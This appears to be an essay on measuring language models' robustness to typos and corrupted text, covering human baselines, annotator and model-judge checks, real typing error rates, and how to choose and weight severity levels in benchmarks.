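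After answering, participants would type out what they thought the problem was. A person who restores the problem correctly but answers 4 has subtracted wrongly. Someone who writes "sold one" and answers 11 has misread the question but subtracted correctly. The scoring should check the words that determine the answer and ignore slips like those Eger and colleagues found in clean text. Asking for the transcription after the answer is safer because telling a model to restate a problem changed its accuracy, and the same could happen with people.

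Participants could also answer "cannot tell". They would get a bonus for right answers and a small penalty for wrong ones, so that they have a reason to use this option honestly. Models should get the same option and scoring rule, or the comparison won't be fair.

Online workers can now paste a problem into a chatbot, a difficulty newer than any of the experiments above. If some of them do, the human baseline will partly measure a language model's performance. Running at least part of the study under supervision would show whether the unsupervised scores are suspiciously high.

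### How many people it would take

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of independent answers needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The required sample is largest when accuracy is 50%. At that accuracy, a margin of error of 5 points with 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 answers per condition. Sixteen conditions require 6,144 answers, or about 308 people answering 20 problems each.

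But 20 answers from one person aren't independent, because a good reader tends to do well on all of them. If m is the number of answers that each person gives in a condition, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person, the experimenter has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. How much this matters depends mostly on how the experimenter divides up the work. Suppose ρ is 0.2:

| Arrangement | Answers per person in each condition | Multiply by | People needed |
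|---|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | – | 1 | 308 |
| Each person sees all eight versions | 2 or 3 | about 1.3 | about 400 |
| Each person sees only one version | 20 | 4.8 | about 1,475 |

Showing everyone all eight versions is clearly better. The value of ρ is unknown. It is probably higher for heavily damaged text, because the readers in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading* differed so much once the experimenters removed the letter cues. A small pilot study could estimate ρ.

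The experiment also needs several hundred different problems. If everyone solved the same ten, the scores would be precise for those ten but might not hold for others. With a 5-point margin of error on each score, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 7 points. A study of this size could therefore easily detect a 20-point gap between people and a model, but not a 4-point one.

### Reading the results

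The invented scores below illustrate the four most important outcomes. The perturbations in the first and third rows aren't among the 16 conditions.

| Perturbation | People, timed | People, untimed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in every word | 82% | 86% | 55% |
| Four typo edits in every word | 4% | 18% | 16% |
| Every word shuffled, no spaces | 1% | 9% | 80% |
| Every word shuffled | 12% | 81% | 60% |

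In the first row, people can read the text and recover the answers but the model fails, so the model has a weakness that users would notice. How much this weakness matters for a homework website depends on how often students make that many typos.

In the second row, people and the model both fail, and there are at least two possible explanations. The damage may have destroyed the answers, or the answers may still be there but neither people nor the model can find them. The transcriptions would help distinguish these cases. If most untimed participants read "onke" as "one" and answer 11, the damage has in effect changed the question, and 3 is no longer the right answer. If most choose "cannot tell" after a long attempt, the information is probably gone. If they give up after ten seconds, the result shows that the task was tedious, but not whether the answers could be recovered.

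In the third row, the reverse of the first, people fail and the model succeeds. Unless the model has memorized the problems, its score shows that most of them are recoverable, so people's failure doesn't make the answer key wrong. The experimenter could check for memorization using newly written problems and the random-letter version. If the result holds up, the items are a fair test of decoding but not of service quality.

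In the last row, people succeed only when they have time. Fully shuffled sentences may well belong there, since most adults can solve an anagram like "eltvew" but few can read it. An experimenter who tested only the timed group would conclude that people can't understand the text and that the model is far better than they are. Testing only the untimed group would make the text seem almost as easy as clean text and the model seem much worse than people.

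Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different uses. Software that answers customers in a live chat should be compared with the timed group, because a human agent would have no time to unscramble words and would ask the customer to type the message again. For software that restores garbled records overnight, the untimed group is the better standard, because the alternative is a clerk who has time to work through the records by hand.

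## Annotators' checks on corrupted questions

Giving damaged questions to several hundred people is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to ask a few annotators, or a language model, to judge whether each question is answerable and natural. A question is answerable if it still contains what a reader needs to reach the original answer, and natural if someone might really have typed it.

An item can pass either check and fail the other, and neither shows how many people would get it right.

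| Damaged text | Still answerable? | Would anyone type it? | What people would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sold nien" | Yes | Yes | Read "nine" and answer 3 |
| "sold none" | No, the answer is now 12 | Yes | Read it easily and answer 12 |
| "dlos enin", with every other word shuffled too | Yes | No | Answer 3, given enough time |
| "sold _i_e" | No | No | Split between 3 and 7 |

The first and third rows get the same answerability judgment, although one takes a moment to read and the other might take minutes. An annotator can also call a question answerable without trying to answer it, so nothing tests whether the judgment is right.

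### The 99.8% figure

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to existing benchmarks and measured how much models' scores shifted. They accepted a change as answer-preserving if it kept the expected answer the same and removed nothing needed to reach it. The changes included typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and quotation marks around the question. They added no typos to equations or mathematical expressions.

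The checks covered the four changes that seemed most likely to break a question: typos, deleting common words, merging words and splitting words. GPT-5, with medium reasoning, judged 100 items for each change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, or 2,400 in total. It found five broken, so 99.8% passed. The typical problems were a split "greater than" and a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities. Three expert annotators judged 35 items for each combination of change and benchmark, or 840 in total.

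The 99.8% pass rate comes from GPT-5's check of 2,400 items. Romanou and colleagues don't report the annotators' pass rate, but their agreement figures suggest that it was lower. The annotators agreed with one another on 89.2% of items, and they would have agreed on more than 99% if they had rejected only 0.2%. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0%. If GPT-5 rejected as few of the annotators' items as it did of the 2,400, nearly all of the 6% on which they disagreed must be items that the annotators rejected and GPT-5 passed. The annotators' pass rate would then be about 94%.

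This is hard to reconcile with their Cohen's kappa of 0.714. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance in the same way as error consistency. If the annotators chose only between pass and fail, that kappa and 89.2% agreement would mean that they rejected about a quarter of the items. But the kappa may also cover the type of problem, which annotators recorded for each item they rejected. Publishing the number of rejected items would resolve the discrepancy.

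The annotators saw the original question beside the damaged one. This helps them notice that "nine" has become "none", since "none" looks normal by itself. But they also know that "onke" used to be "nine", so they can't judge well whether someone who saw only "onke" would work that out. GPT-5 has another advantage as a judge, because language models can read some text that most people can't read at normal speed. Its approval is therefore better evidence that an item is recoverable than that it is readable.

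### How heavy the typos were

The appendix to Brittlebench gives the typo settings as 0.5 per word and 0.5 per character. The typos come from AugLy, a library whose text changes are built on another library, nlpaug. In nlpaug, the character setting is the share of characters to change in each chosen word. If it means the same here, half of the words would have about half of their letters changed. In "muffins", that would be three or four of the seven letters.

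Even milder noise settings can make text hard to read. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) applied three kinds of nlpaug noise in a row, each at 0.3, and one result was "The qTuXi bro wn fox uVm)s ob3r the la_k dog." Most people can repair this sentence only because they already know it.

The models' scores suggest that the typos in Brittlebench were lighter than the settings imply. They lowered most models' scores by 7 to 10 points, whereas four edits in half of the words lowered Qwen3-30B's score by more than 60 points in the arithmetic tests by Zhuo and colleagues. The comparison is rough, though, because multiple-choice options make damaged questions easier to answer. It's safer to call the questions with these typos mostly answerable than readable.

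### Failures on answerable questions

The table shows how many points three models lost, averaged over the six benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 78.6% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Runs of up to ten spaces inserted | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
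| Some words split in two | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 16.5 |
| Worst of three kinds of paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

Romanou and colleagues summarise the word-level changes by the largest drop, 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. Claude's largest drop comes from the inserted spaces, which neither the annotators nor the GPT-5 judge checked. Taking the worst of six results also exaggerates the typical loss, much as it did when Jia and Liang took the worst of several answers from people. The average loss across all six word-level changes is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5.

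Perhaps half of GPT-5's 9.3-point loss on typos comes from a general sensitivity to changed prompts rather than difficulty with misspelled words. The model lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under every other change, including fluent paraphrases, except deleted words and padding at the ends of the question.

In a separate comparison on the same benchmarks, written reasoning made little difference for Claude. Three word-level changes lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

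The quotation marks are the clearest case of a failure people would find strange, because they leave every word intact. Qwen3-8B still lost 16.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Llama was probably failing to answer in the required format rather than misunderstanding the questions.

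Code-writing tests show another failure of this kind. Qwen-32B's score on the HumanEval test fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level changes because the model copied the corrupted text into its programs. One program contained "i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. An annotator who checked only whether the request was understandable would not have predicted this failure.

### Rankings and brittleness scores

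Applying a single change to a benchmark altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the rankings most. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original rankings was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines, against 0.82 for typos. But the 63% figure counts a swap between two nearly tied models the same as a complete reversal. Each test also ran only once, so the results don't show how often the rankings would change if the models answered the original questions twice.

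Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from changes to the prompt. For question i, let pᵢ be the share of its versions that the model gets right, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over all n questions in a benchmark. The brittleness score is then

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

The denominator is the total variance of the model's right and wrong answers. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from questions the model gets right in one version and wrong in another. A question the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the numerator.

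Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four versions. It gets every version of two questions right, half the versions of the third, and none of the fourth. It is right 10 times out of 16, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Only the third question has results that vary between versions. Its variance is 0.25, which averages 0.0625 over the four questions. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between versions, which here is 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%. The real scores were around half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

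Romanou and colleagues point out that harsher changes raise this score automatically. Adding unreadable items would therefore make the same models look more brittle, and scores based on different sets of changes aren't comparable.

### Are unreadable items still needed?

A test designer doesn't need unreadable items to show that a model fails on questions people can answer. Qwen3-8B's trouble with quotation marks is more convincing evidence than a failure on anagrams because unreadable text can't explain the errors.

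Mild changes are less useful for comparing the strongest models, because these often lose only a few points. The 95% intervals for the largest word-level drops run from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so it is uncertain which of the two loses more. Both models have several successors, which may lose even less. Heavier damage could separate such models, but mainly by how well they decode damaged text.

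Some pairs of mild changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points on one benchmark. The annotators checked the changes only one at a time, so a designer who uses pairs should check those as well.

### Would anyone have typed it?

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how natural typos looked. They built MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the same row, adds an extra letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters that different hands type. It alters long words more often than short ones, and never changes a word's first letter, digits, or number words such as "nine".

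For each language, at least 15 people rated 30 damaged sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a program that made the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard. They saw only the damaged sentences and said whether the typos in each looked natural. English raters approved an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 others. MulTypo scored higher by a statistically significant margin in every language except Arabic, where the random edits scored slightly higher, at 6.6 against 6.0.

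Annotators saw five sentences from each program at each of three typo rates, 10%, 40% and 70%, where the rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words. In every language, they found sentences with more typos less natural, although MulTypo still scored highest at the higher rates. Zhao and colleagues don't give the numbers for each rate in their text, but English raters approved an average of 10 sentences out of 15. If approval fell as the typo rate rose, they approved on average at most 3.3 of the five sentences at the 70% rate, and possibly none.

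The ratings therefore support MulTypo's choice of mistakes, but not a claim that people make seven typos in every ten words. They also don't show whether people could understand the sentences. Only measurements of real typing can show how often people make mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the sentences. It rated MulTypo higher in every language, including Arabic, but often approved more MulTypo sentences than people did. In English it approved 13.5 of them. In Armenian it approved 12.2 of them and 0.6 of the others, while people approved 10.2 and 4.9. Gemini could help choose between two typo programs, but its approval rate is a poor estimate of people's.

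### How models did on the two kinds of typo

Zhao and colleagues compared the two programs on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, using English, German, French and Hindi where the tasks were available:

| Task | Kind of typo | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Random | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| | Keyboard-based | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading comprehension | Random | 74.8% | 63.2% | 56.2% |
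| | Keyboard-based | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Random | 56.3% | 48.8% | 40.7% |
| | Keyboard-based | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% |

They suggest that models cope better with keyboard-based typos because they have seen similar mistakes in training. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap is 27 points in arithmetic and only 2 to 6 points in the other two tasks. In the HIVE tests, random wrong letters lowered models' scores by only about half a point more than letters from neighbouring keys did.

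MulTypo protects numbers, which might explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues say the random program makes the same edits without the keyboard rules, but not whether it also protects numbers and first letters. If it doesn't, it could turn "nine" into "none" or change a digit, which would ruin an arithmetic problem but often wouldn't matter in a reading passage. Running the random program with the same protections would test this.

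### Annotators who answer the questions themselves

Annotators can also do the task itself on the damaged text, which comes closer to a human baseline. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale in *Adversarial GLUE*, using text altered by programs that search for small edits that make a model answer wrongly. Some edits misspelled words, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", while others replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive and whether two questions meant the same thing.

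Five trained online workers labelled each altered example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Across most of the editing programs and tasks, more than 85% of the successful attacks did not reach the final set. Wang and colleagues give an overall figure of around 90% in their summary.

People made only some of these rejections, although the summary attributes them to changed meanings and misled annotators. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples, either because they didn't fool all three models used to create the set or because they changed more than 15% of the words. Of the examples that people saw, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because the majority chose a different label. People therefore rejected 50% to 70% of what they saw, which is still a high rate for text with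 few changed words.

Annotators agreed more on misspelled examples than on those with synonyms. On film reviews, before the human filtering, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.50 for one misspelling program and 0.20 for one synonym program. It was also higher for misspellings on the other four tasks. Readers can often work out the intended word from a misspelling, but a synonym can change a sentence's meaning while leaving it fluent. Readable text can therefore have doubtful labels too.

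Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the examples they kept, calculated by comparing one randomly chosen annotator with the majority. But they kept only examples on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so selection alone guaranteed an expected score of at least 80%. A fair human baseline would need new people to label the examples, including some that the first group rejected.

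### A language model as the only judge

The newest of these checks uses no human raters. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free IBM service that offers 68 ways to change a text. One of its aims is to let different studies use exactly the same edits, since "typos" can mean one slip in a sentence or four edits in every word.

Tran used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, to judge whether the original and changed texts in 313 pairs meant the same. The model approved 100% of layout changes, 74% of word-level changes such as typos, and 15% of control changes meant to alter the content. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, because a judge could easily approve a pair that barely differed.

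The control group's low score shows that the judge didn't simply approve everything. But all the pairs came from six original texts, so the percentages may not hold for other texts. Some changes to individual characters also scored low, which Tran explains by saying that a reader would still recover the meaning. This may be true, but no reader took part, and Tran disregards the judge's verdict exactly where it was unfavourable.

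The 74% pass rate for word-level changes is far below the 99.8% in Brittlebench, but the edits, texts and judges were different, and the judges answered different questions. A judge may decide that dropping a word from a test question slightly changes its meaning but leaves it answerable. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question the judge was asked.

Tran also gives a reason to look at individual answers after the check. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty answers for each of several models on a set of science questions. Their average accuracy stayed almost the same because the edit corrected about as many mistakes as it caused. The average therefore doesn't show the answers that went from right to wrong, which a user would notice.

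## Errors in real use and the choice of severity levels

Annotators can say whether a typo looks natural, but not how often people make it. Typing tests can measure that frequency because the experimenter knows what each person was supposed to type.

### Typing errors on phones and computers

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, had 37,370 volunteers each copy 15 English sentences on their own phones, with whatever autocorrection they normally used. They averaged 36.2 words a minute, with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%.

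The error rate for a sentence is the edit distance between the sentence shown and the sentence typed, divided by the length of the longer one. It leaves out any mistake that the volunteer deleted or the phone corrected. This suits a benchmark, because a model also receives the finished message. The rate also counts errors other than mistyped keys. Forgetting the word "the" adds four to the distance, counting the space, and a missing capital or comma presumably adds one.

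*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test with 168,960 people on computer keyboards. It also reviews older typewriter studies, in which typists made errors at rates of 1.0% to 3.2% when told not to correct them. Those rates include every mistake, whereas people at a computer can delete many of theirs before anyone sees them.

The typewriter studies also recorded which mistakes people made. Skilled typists added or dropped letters more often than they replaced them, while beginners learning to touch-type did the opposite. If this still holds, a benchmark with only wrong-key errors resembles beginners' typing. It is also harsher than one with a realistic mix of errors, since replaced letters did much more harm than doubled ones in the HIVE tests.

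People may type more carefully in a test than in ordinary messages. Palin and colleagues cite a field study by Komninos and colleagues that recorded 12 people's phone typing for 28 days. An average session had about 34 keystrokes and 1.98 "uncorrected words". Since 34 keystrokes make about six words, a third of the words may have been wrong, or the count may have included names and slang. The sample of 12 people is also too small to settle the question.

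### Who and what the typing tests missed

Both large studies recruited through a typing-test website, and their participants were 24 years old on average. English was the native language of 68% of the phone group and 85% of the computer group. In the computer group, 72% had taken a typing course.

Only 19% of the more than 260,000 people who started the phone test finished both it and the questionnaire. Palin and colleagues then removed about a quarter of those, including anyone over 61, anyone who left more than 25% errors, and anyone who paused for more than five seconds within a sentence. These are sensible ways to remove distracted volunteers, but they probably also removed some people with tremors or other motor impairments. The computer test allowed pauses of up to 50 seconds but had the same 25% limit on errors.

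A copying test also misses spelling mistakes, because the correct spelling is on the screen. Someone who would write "recieve" in an email can copy "receive" without trouble. The 2.3% figure therefore probably leaves out many of the errors that second-language writers and people with dyslexia make when they write their own sentences. Such errors can be common. Spellings based on sound made up about a third of Belinkov and Bisk's German sample.

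Search queries and chat logs contain people's own spelling, but nobody recorded what the writers meant to type. An analyst can count words that aren't in a dictionary, but this gives a poor estimate of the error rate. Palin and colleagues note that more than 20% of the words on Twitter can fall outside a general vocabulary, compared with 0.8% and 2.2% in the two collections that supplied their test sentences. Many of the unknown words are names, slang or hashtags. The count would also miss "sold none" for "sold nine", because "none" is in the dictionary. For a better estimate, people would need to read a sample of messages in context and write down what each was supposed to say.

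Scanning and speech recognition need their own measurements because they produce different errors. Scanning software confuses similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m", and its errors cluster on faded pages. A speech recogniser usually writes real words, so "sold nine" may become "sold fine", with no misspelling. A designer can run the software on a sample of real pages or recordings and compare the output with a careful human transcript. The sample must include bad faxes and noisy calls, or the average error rate will reflect only clean pages and recordings.

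### From damaged characters to damaged words

Typing studies report the share of wrong characters, but many benchmarks set the share of damaged words. If each character has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a word of L letters survives with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. The share of damaged words is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

For five-letter words, this gives:

| Wrong characters | Damaged words |
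|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 9.6% |
| 2.3%, the phone average | 11.0% |
| 10% | 41.0% |
| 40% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 96.9% |

The 11.0% is close to the highest share of damaged words possible at the phone average of 2.3%. At that rate, a hundred five-letter words contain 11.5 errors on average, so at most 11.5% of the words would be damaged, with one error in each. Real errors cluster, which leaves more words intact.

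Errors are also concentrated among certain people. Suppose nine people get 1% of characters wrong and a tenth gets 14% wrong. Their average is 2.3%, but the nine damage 4.9% of their words and the tenth damages 53%. A benchmark set to the average rate would damage 11% of words, which is too harsh for the nine and far too mild for the tenth.

In the HIVE tests, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words had an error. The average phone typist would make slightly fewer errors than that, but the tenth person in the example would make far more. A service whose model copes well with average typing could therefore still fail some users regularly.

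### Deleting half of the characters

In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) test software that tries to tell machine-written text from human writing in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They alter the machine-written texts in seven ways to see whether the software still recognises them. One alteration deletes each character with probability 0.5, which they say "emulates natural typing errors and small text corruption".

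That rate is more than 20 times the phone average. It would damage 96.9% of five-character words, and even among three-character words 87.5% would lose something. If Maria's question lost half of its 54 letters, it might read:

> Mia bkd tle mfs d sd ne. Hw mn mus rmi?

The English example is only a rough guide to scripts in which vowels are often marks attached to consonants. Devalla and colleagues write that their deletions respect these groupings of consonants and marks, and that they have little effect on readability in most cases. That is hard to believe for any text that has lost half its characters.

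The deletions preserve the correct label, since a machine-written essay with half its characters missing is still machine-written. But the alterations are supposed to imitate what someone might do to escape detection, and a student can't hand in an essay the teacher can't read. The test might still show how the software behaves on badly corrupted files, though that is a different question from how it handles realistic attempts to escape detection.

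The published scores average all seven alterations, so this one affects the overall result. For Hindi, the macro-F1 (the average of a detector's F1 on human and machine-written texts) of XLM-RoBERTa-Large, one of the better detectors, fell from 96.0 on unaltered text to 61.3 on altered text. The average across alterations doesn't show how much of that fall came from text that nobody would submit.

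Despite the fall, the detector could still tell the two kinds of text apart. On the altered texts, it had a 99.4% chance of giving a random machine-written text a higher machine score than a random human one. The problem was probably the cutoff for calling a text machine-written, which came from clean text. Adjusting a cutoff is much easier than building a new detector.

### Realistic mistakes in a translation request

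Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tried harder to imitate real writers. They damaged the instructions that ask a model to translate, using seven error profiles:

- common spelling mistakes and typos
- words spelled by ear, as a speaker of another language might write them
- simplified phrases typical of English learners
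- casual wording, such as "pls"
- simplified phrases with spelling mistakes
- casual wording with spelling mistakes
- random slips, as an unrealistic comparison

The tests covered six models on three language pairs, with 500 passages for each. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both several generations old.

Schmidtová and colleagues took the mix of spelling mistakes from Cook's 1997 study of native and second-language writers, but chose the error rates by hand. They varied the probability of an error on each character from 0 to 0.4 and suggest that the upper end might represent less proficient writers, including children. A true rate of 0.4 would damage 92% of five-letter words, by the formula above.

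The true error rate is lower than the setting because the program skips a character if the mistake it randomly picks doesn't apply there. For example, a confusion between "a" and "e" can't happen to a "t". The example at 0.4 begins "Tranzlate dhiss from", with one of the three words intact. A designer should therefore count the errors in the finished text and report that number.

To compare such different profiles, Schmidtová and colleagues measured how similar each damaged instruction was to the original, then how closely translation quality followed that similarity. The correlation was 0.77 for random slips, 0.49 for realistic spelling mistakes and 0.18 for simplified phrases. They conclude that models tolerate realistic errors better than random ones and are barely affected by simple phrasing. The order is plausible, but a correlation measures how consistently quality falls, not how far,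 so even a tiny loss would have a correlation of 1 if it followed similarity perfectly.

Their most useful result for test designers is that the choice of wording among correctly spelled instructions affected quality more than the vast majority of realistic errors did. Part of the loss was also harmless to a human user. As errors increased, the models tended to add text around the translation, such as a comment or a copy of the request, and automatic scoring penalises the extra words even when the translation is fine.

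They also tried random slips heavy enough to make the instruction largely unreadable. One instruction began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Models sometimes asked what the user wanted, but they often produced a valid translation.

This is weak evidence that they could read the garbled words. The names of the two languages and the passage were intact, and an instruction containing only those also gave reasonable translations. Replacing the instruction with random letters would show how much the garbled words contributed. The setup resembles a user pasting in a letter and misspelling the request above it, but a user who types the letter too will make typing errors in both.

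### Levels fixed in advance

Other benchmarks use round numbers for their severity levels. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) puts typos, doubled letters and missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. It justifies these levels as ranging from minor errors to more significant disruptions, not by how often people make such errors.

The lowest severity level happens to be realistic. If each damaged word has five letters and one of them is wrong, the three levels correspond to errors in 2%, 6% and 10% of characters. The lowest is near the average error rate on phones, while the highest is more than four times that average.

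Kodavali and Singh also argue that the damaged questions keep the statistical properties of the originals. They compared the word-frequency distributions of the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found no significant difference (p = 0.975). But a high p-value doesn't prove that two distributions are the same, and this comparison could hardly detect typos. If every "muffins" became "mufifns", the misspelling would occur as often as the original word did, and the distribution of frequencies would not change.

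The tested models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the effects varied a lot. Typos lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini by as much as 10.6% on MMLU, while Gemma-2-2B did slightly better with typos than without them on the harder MMLU-Pro. A small model can gain a little by chance when it is already guessing on many questions.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose milder levels for French. They put keyboard typos into 5% or 10% of words, removed accents from 5% or 10%, or removed apostrophes from 2.5% or 5%. The apostrophe rates are lower because few French words have one. Each heavier version keeps all the edits of the lighter version and adds more, so any difference between them comes from the additional edits. They also report the actual rates, which for typos were 5.00% and 10.14% of words.

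Two language models screened all 4,200 question sets, and three annotators checked 236 of them. Yu and colleagues replaced only four sets, so nearly all the questions were probably still answerable.

The typo levels are close to the rate of errors people leave in a typing test. The accent levels are probably less realistic, even though they look equally mild. Someone who writes "ecole" for "école" because accents are awkward to type will probably leave them out everywhere, while other writers will include them all, so hardly anyone drops the accents from a random tenth of their words.

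At these levels, the six models lost little accuracy. Across all three kinds of error, the heavier versions lowered it by 0.63 to 1.79 points, and typos alone lowered it by 0.89 to 4.02. When an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had usually given its two most likely answers nearly equal probability.

Models are harder to tell apart at mild severity levels. Even with 3,360 test questions, only two of the six overall losses were statistically significant. A designer who wants realistic levels therefore needs many more questions than one who uses heavy damage, or must accept that several models will tie.

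Running a spelling and grammar checker first recovered between 0.21 and 0.92 points at the heavier level. Many services could do the same, and some phones already do so before the user sends the text. For such a service, only the damage that remains after correction matters.

### Rules for choosing severity

| Rule | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in a software setting | Only the software | Equal steps don't do equal damage |
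| Stop at a human threshold | An experiment with people for each kind of damage | Shows what people can read, not what they send |
| Keep only answerable items | A check of every item by people or a model | Allows anagrams, and can leave easier questions at the heavy levels |
| Match measured use | A sample of real inputs with the intended text | Contains almost no heavy damage |
| Plot a full severity curve | Every question at many levels | Doesn't pick a winner when the curves cross |

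Equal steps in severity are simple to set and easy for others to reproduce, but they can mislead. Raising the character error rate from 0 to 10% damages 41% of five-letter words, while raising it from 30% to 40% damages only another 9%. A scale with evenly spaced character error rates therefore puts most of its levels where nearly every word is already wrong. Schmidtová and colleagues partly avoid this by plotting quality against the similarity between the damaged and original instructions. However, one of their similarity measures comes from a small neural network, and typos may make its output less reliable too.

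A human threshold helps to decide which failures users can fairly complain about, but it doesn't measure how often the inputs that cause them occur. People can read a sentence with swapped letters in every long word, but they rarely receive one, so a model's score at the threshold could be far from its score in ordinary use.

Answerability filters can distort a severity curve. Suppose 95 of 100 questions are still answerable when 10% of their words are damaged, but only 40 when every word is damaged. Those 40 probably include many that give their numbers as digits or mention the important facts twice. They may already have been easier for the model, so its accuracy would seem to fall less than it does. Using the same 40 questions at every level avoids this problem. Reviewing the original and both damaged versions of each question as a set, as Yu and colleagues did, makes it easy to keep the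 questions the same.

Matching a test's severity levels to measured use gives the best forecast of everyday failures, provided that the records cover the right people. Service logs may miss people who stopped using the model because it kept misreading their messages. A designer who relies on those logs could conclude that hardly anyone types badly.

A random sample of real inputs can also contain too few severe errors to measure their effect. If one input in a thousand is completely garbled, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The designer can avoid this by testing the same number of questions at every severity level, then weighting the results by how often each level occurs in real use. This takes more runs than sampling real traffic, since 500 questions at five levels require 2,500 answers from each model, but it shows how performance changes with severity and also gives an estimate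 of performance in ordinary use.

### How the weights choose the winner

Here are two invented models tested at five levels of damage. The last row is an invented estimate of how often each level occurs in use.

| Damaged words | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 94% | 93% | 80% | 55% |
| Model B | 92% | 92% | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| Share of real inputs | 60% | 30% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

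A benchmark that averages the four damaged levels equally gives A a score of (94 + 93 + 80 + 55)/4, or 80.5%, and B a score of 89.3%, almost 9 points higher.

Weighting each level by its share of real inputs reverses the result:

$$A: 0.6(94)+0.3(94)+0.09(93)+0.009(80)+0.001(55)=93.7$$

$$B: 0.6(92)+0.3(92)+0.09(91)+0.009(88)+0.001(86)=91.9$$

A is 2 points better than B on each of the levels that together make up 99% of use. B's 31-point lead on completely damaged text contributes only 0.03 points to the weighted score because such text is rare.

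The usage shares are estimates, and a large enough error in them would change which model is better. Averaged over the two heavy levels in the same nine-to-one proportion, B leads by 10.3 points. If those levels make up a share h of all inputs, the models tie when 2(1 − h) = 10.3h, which gives h = 16.3%. Heavy damage would have to be about 16 times as common as estimated before B became the better choice. An error that large is unlikely for a homework website with good logs, but quite possible for a service that has never measured its inputs.

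### Rare inputs with expensive mistakes

Usage weights treat all wrong answers as equally harmful. Suppose the models work for a pharmacy, where most messages are typed questions about opening hours and the badly damaged 1% are scanned prescriptions. Out of 100,000 inputs, the models make these mistakes:

| Damaged words | Inputs | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 99,000 | 6,030 | 8,010 |
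| 40% or 100% | 1,000 | 225 | 122 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,255 | 8,132 |

Choosing A avoids 1,980 mistakes about matters such as opening hours, and choosing B avoids 103 mistakes with prescriptions. B is therefore better if a prescription mistake does more than about 19 times (1,980/103) as much harm as an ordinary one. A prescription mistake probably does far more harm than that if no one checks the result.

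The same reasoning gives a general rule for weights. If level s has a share fₛ of the inputs and a mistake there costs cₛ, its weight should be

$$w_s=\frac{f_s c_s}{\sum_t f_t c_t}$$

If an error on a prescription counts 50 times as much as an error on any other input, the heavily damaged 1% of inputs gets about 34% of the weight. The scores become 88.4% for A and 90.5% for B.

The extra weight is given because the text involves prescriptions, not because it is damaged, so a garbled question about opening hours deserves no more weight than a clean one.

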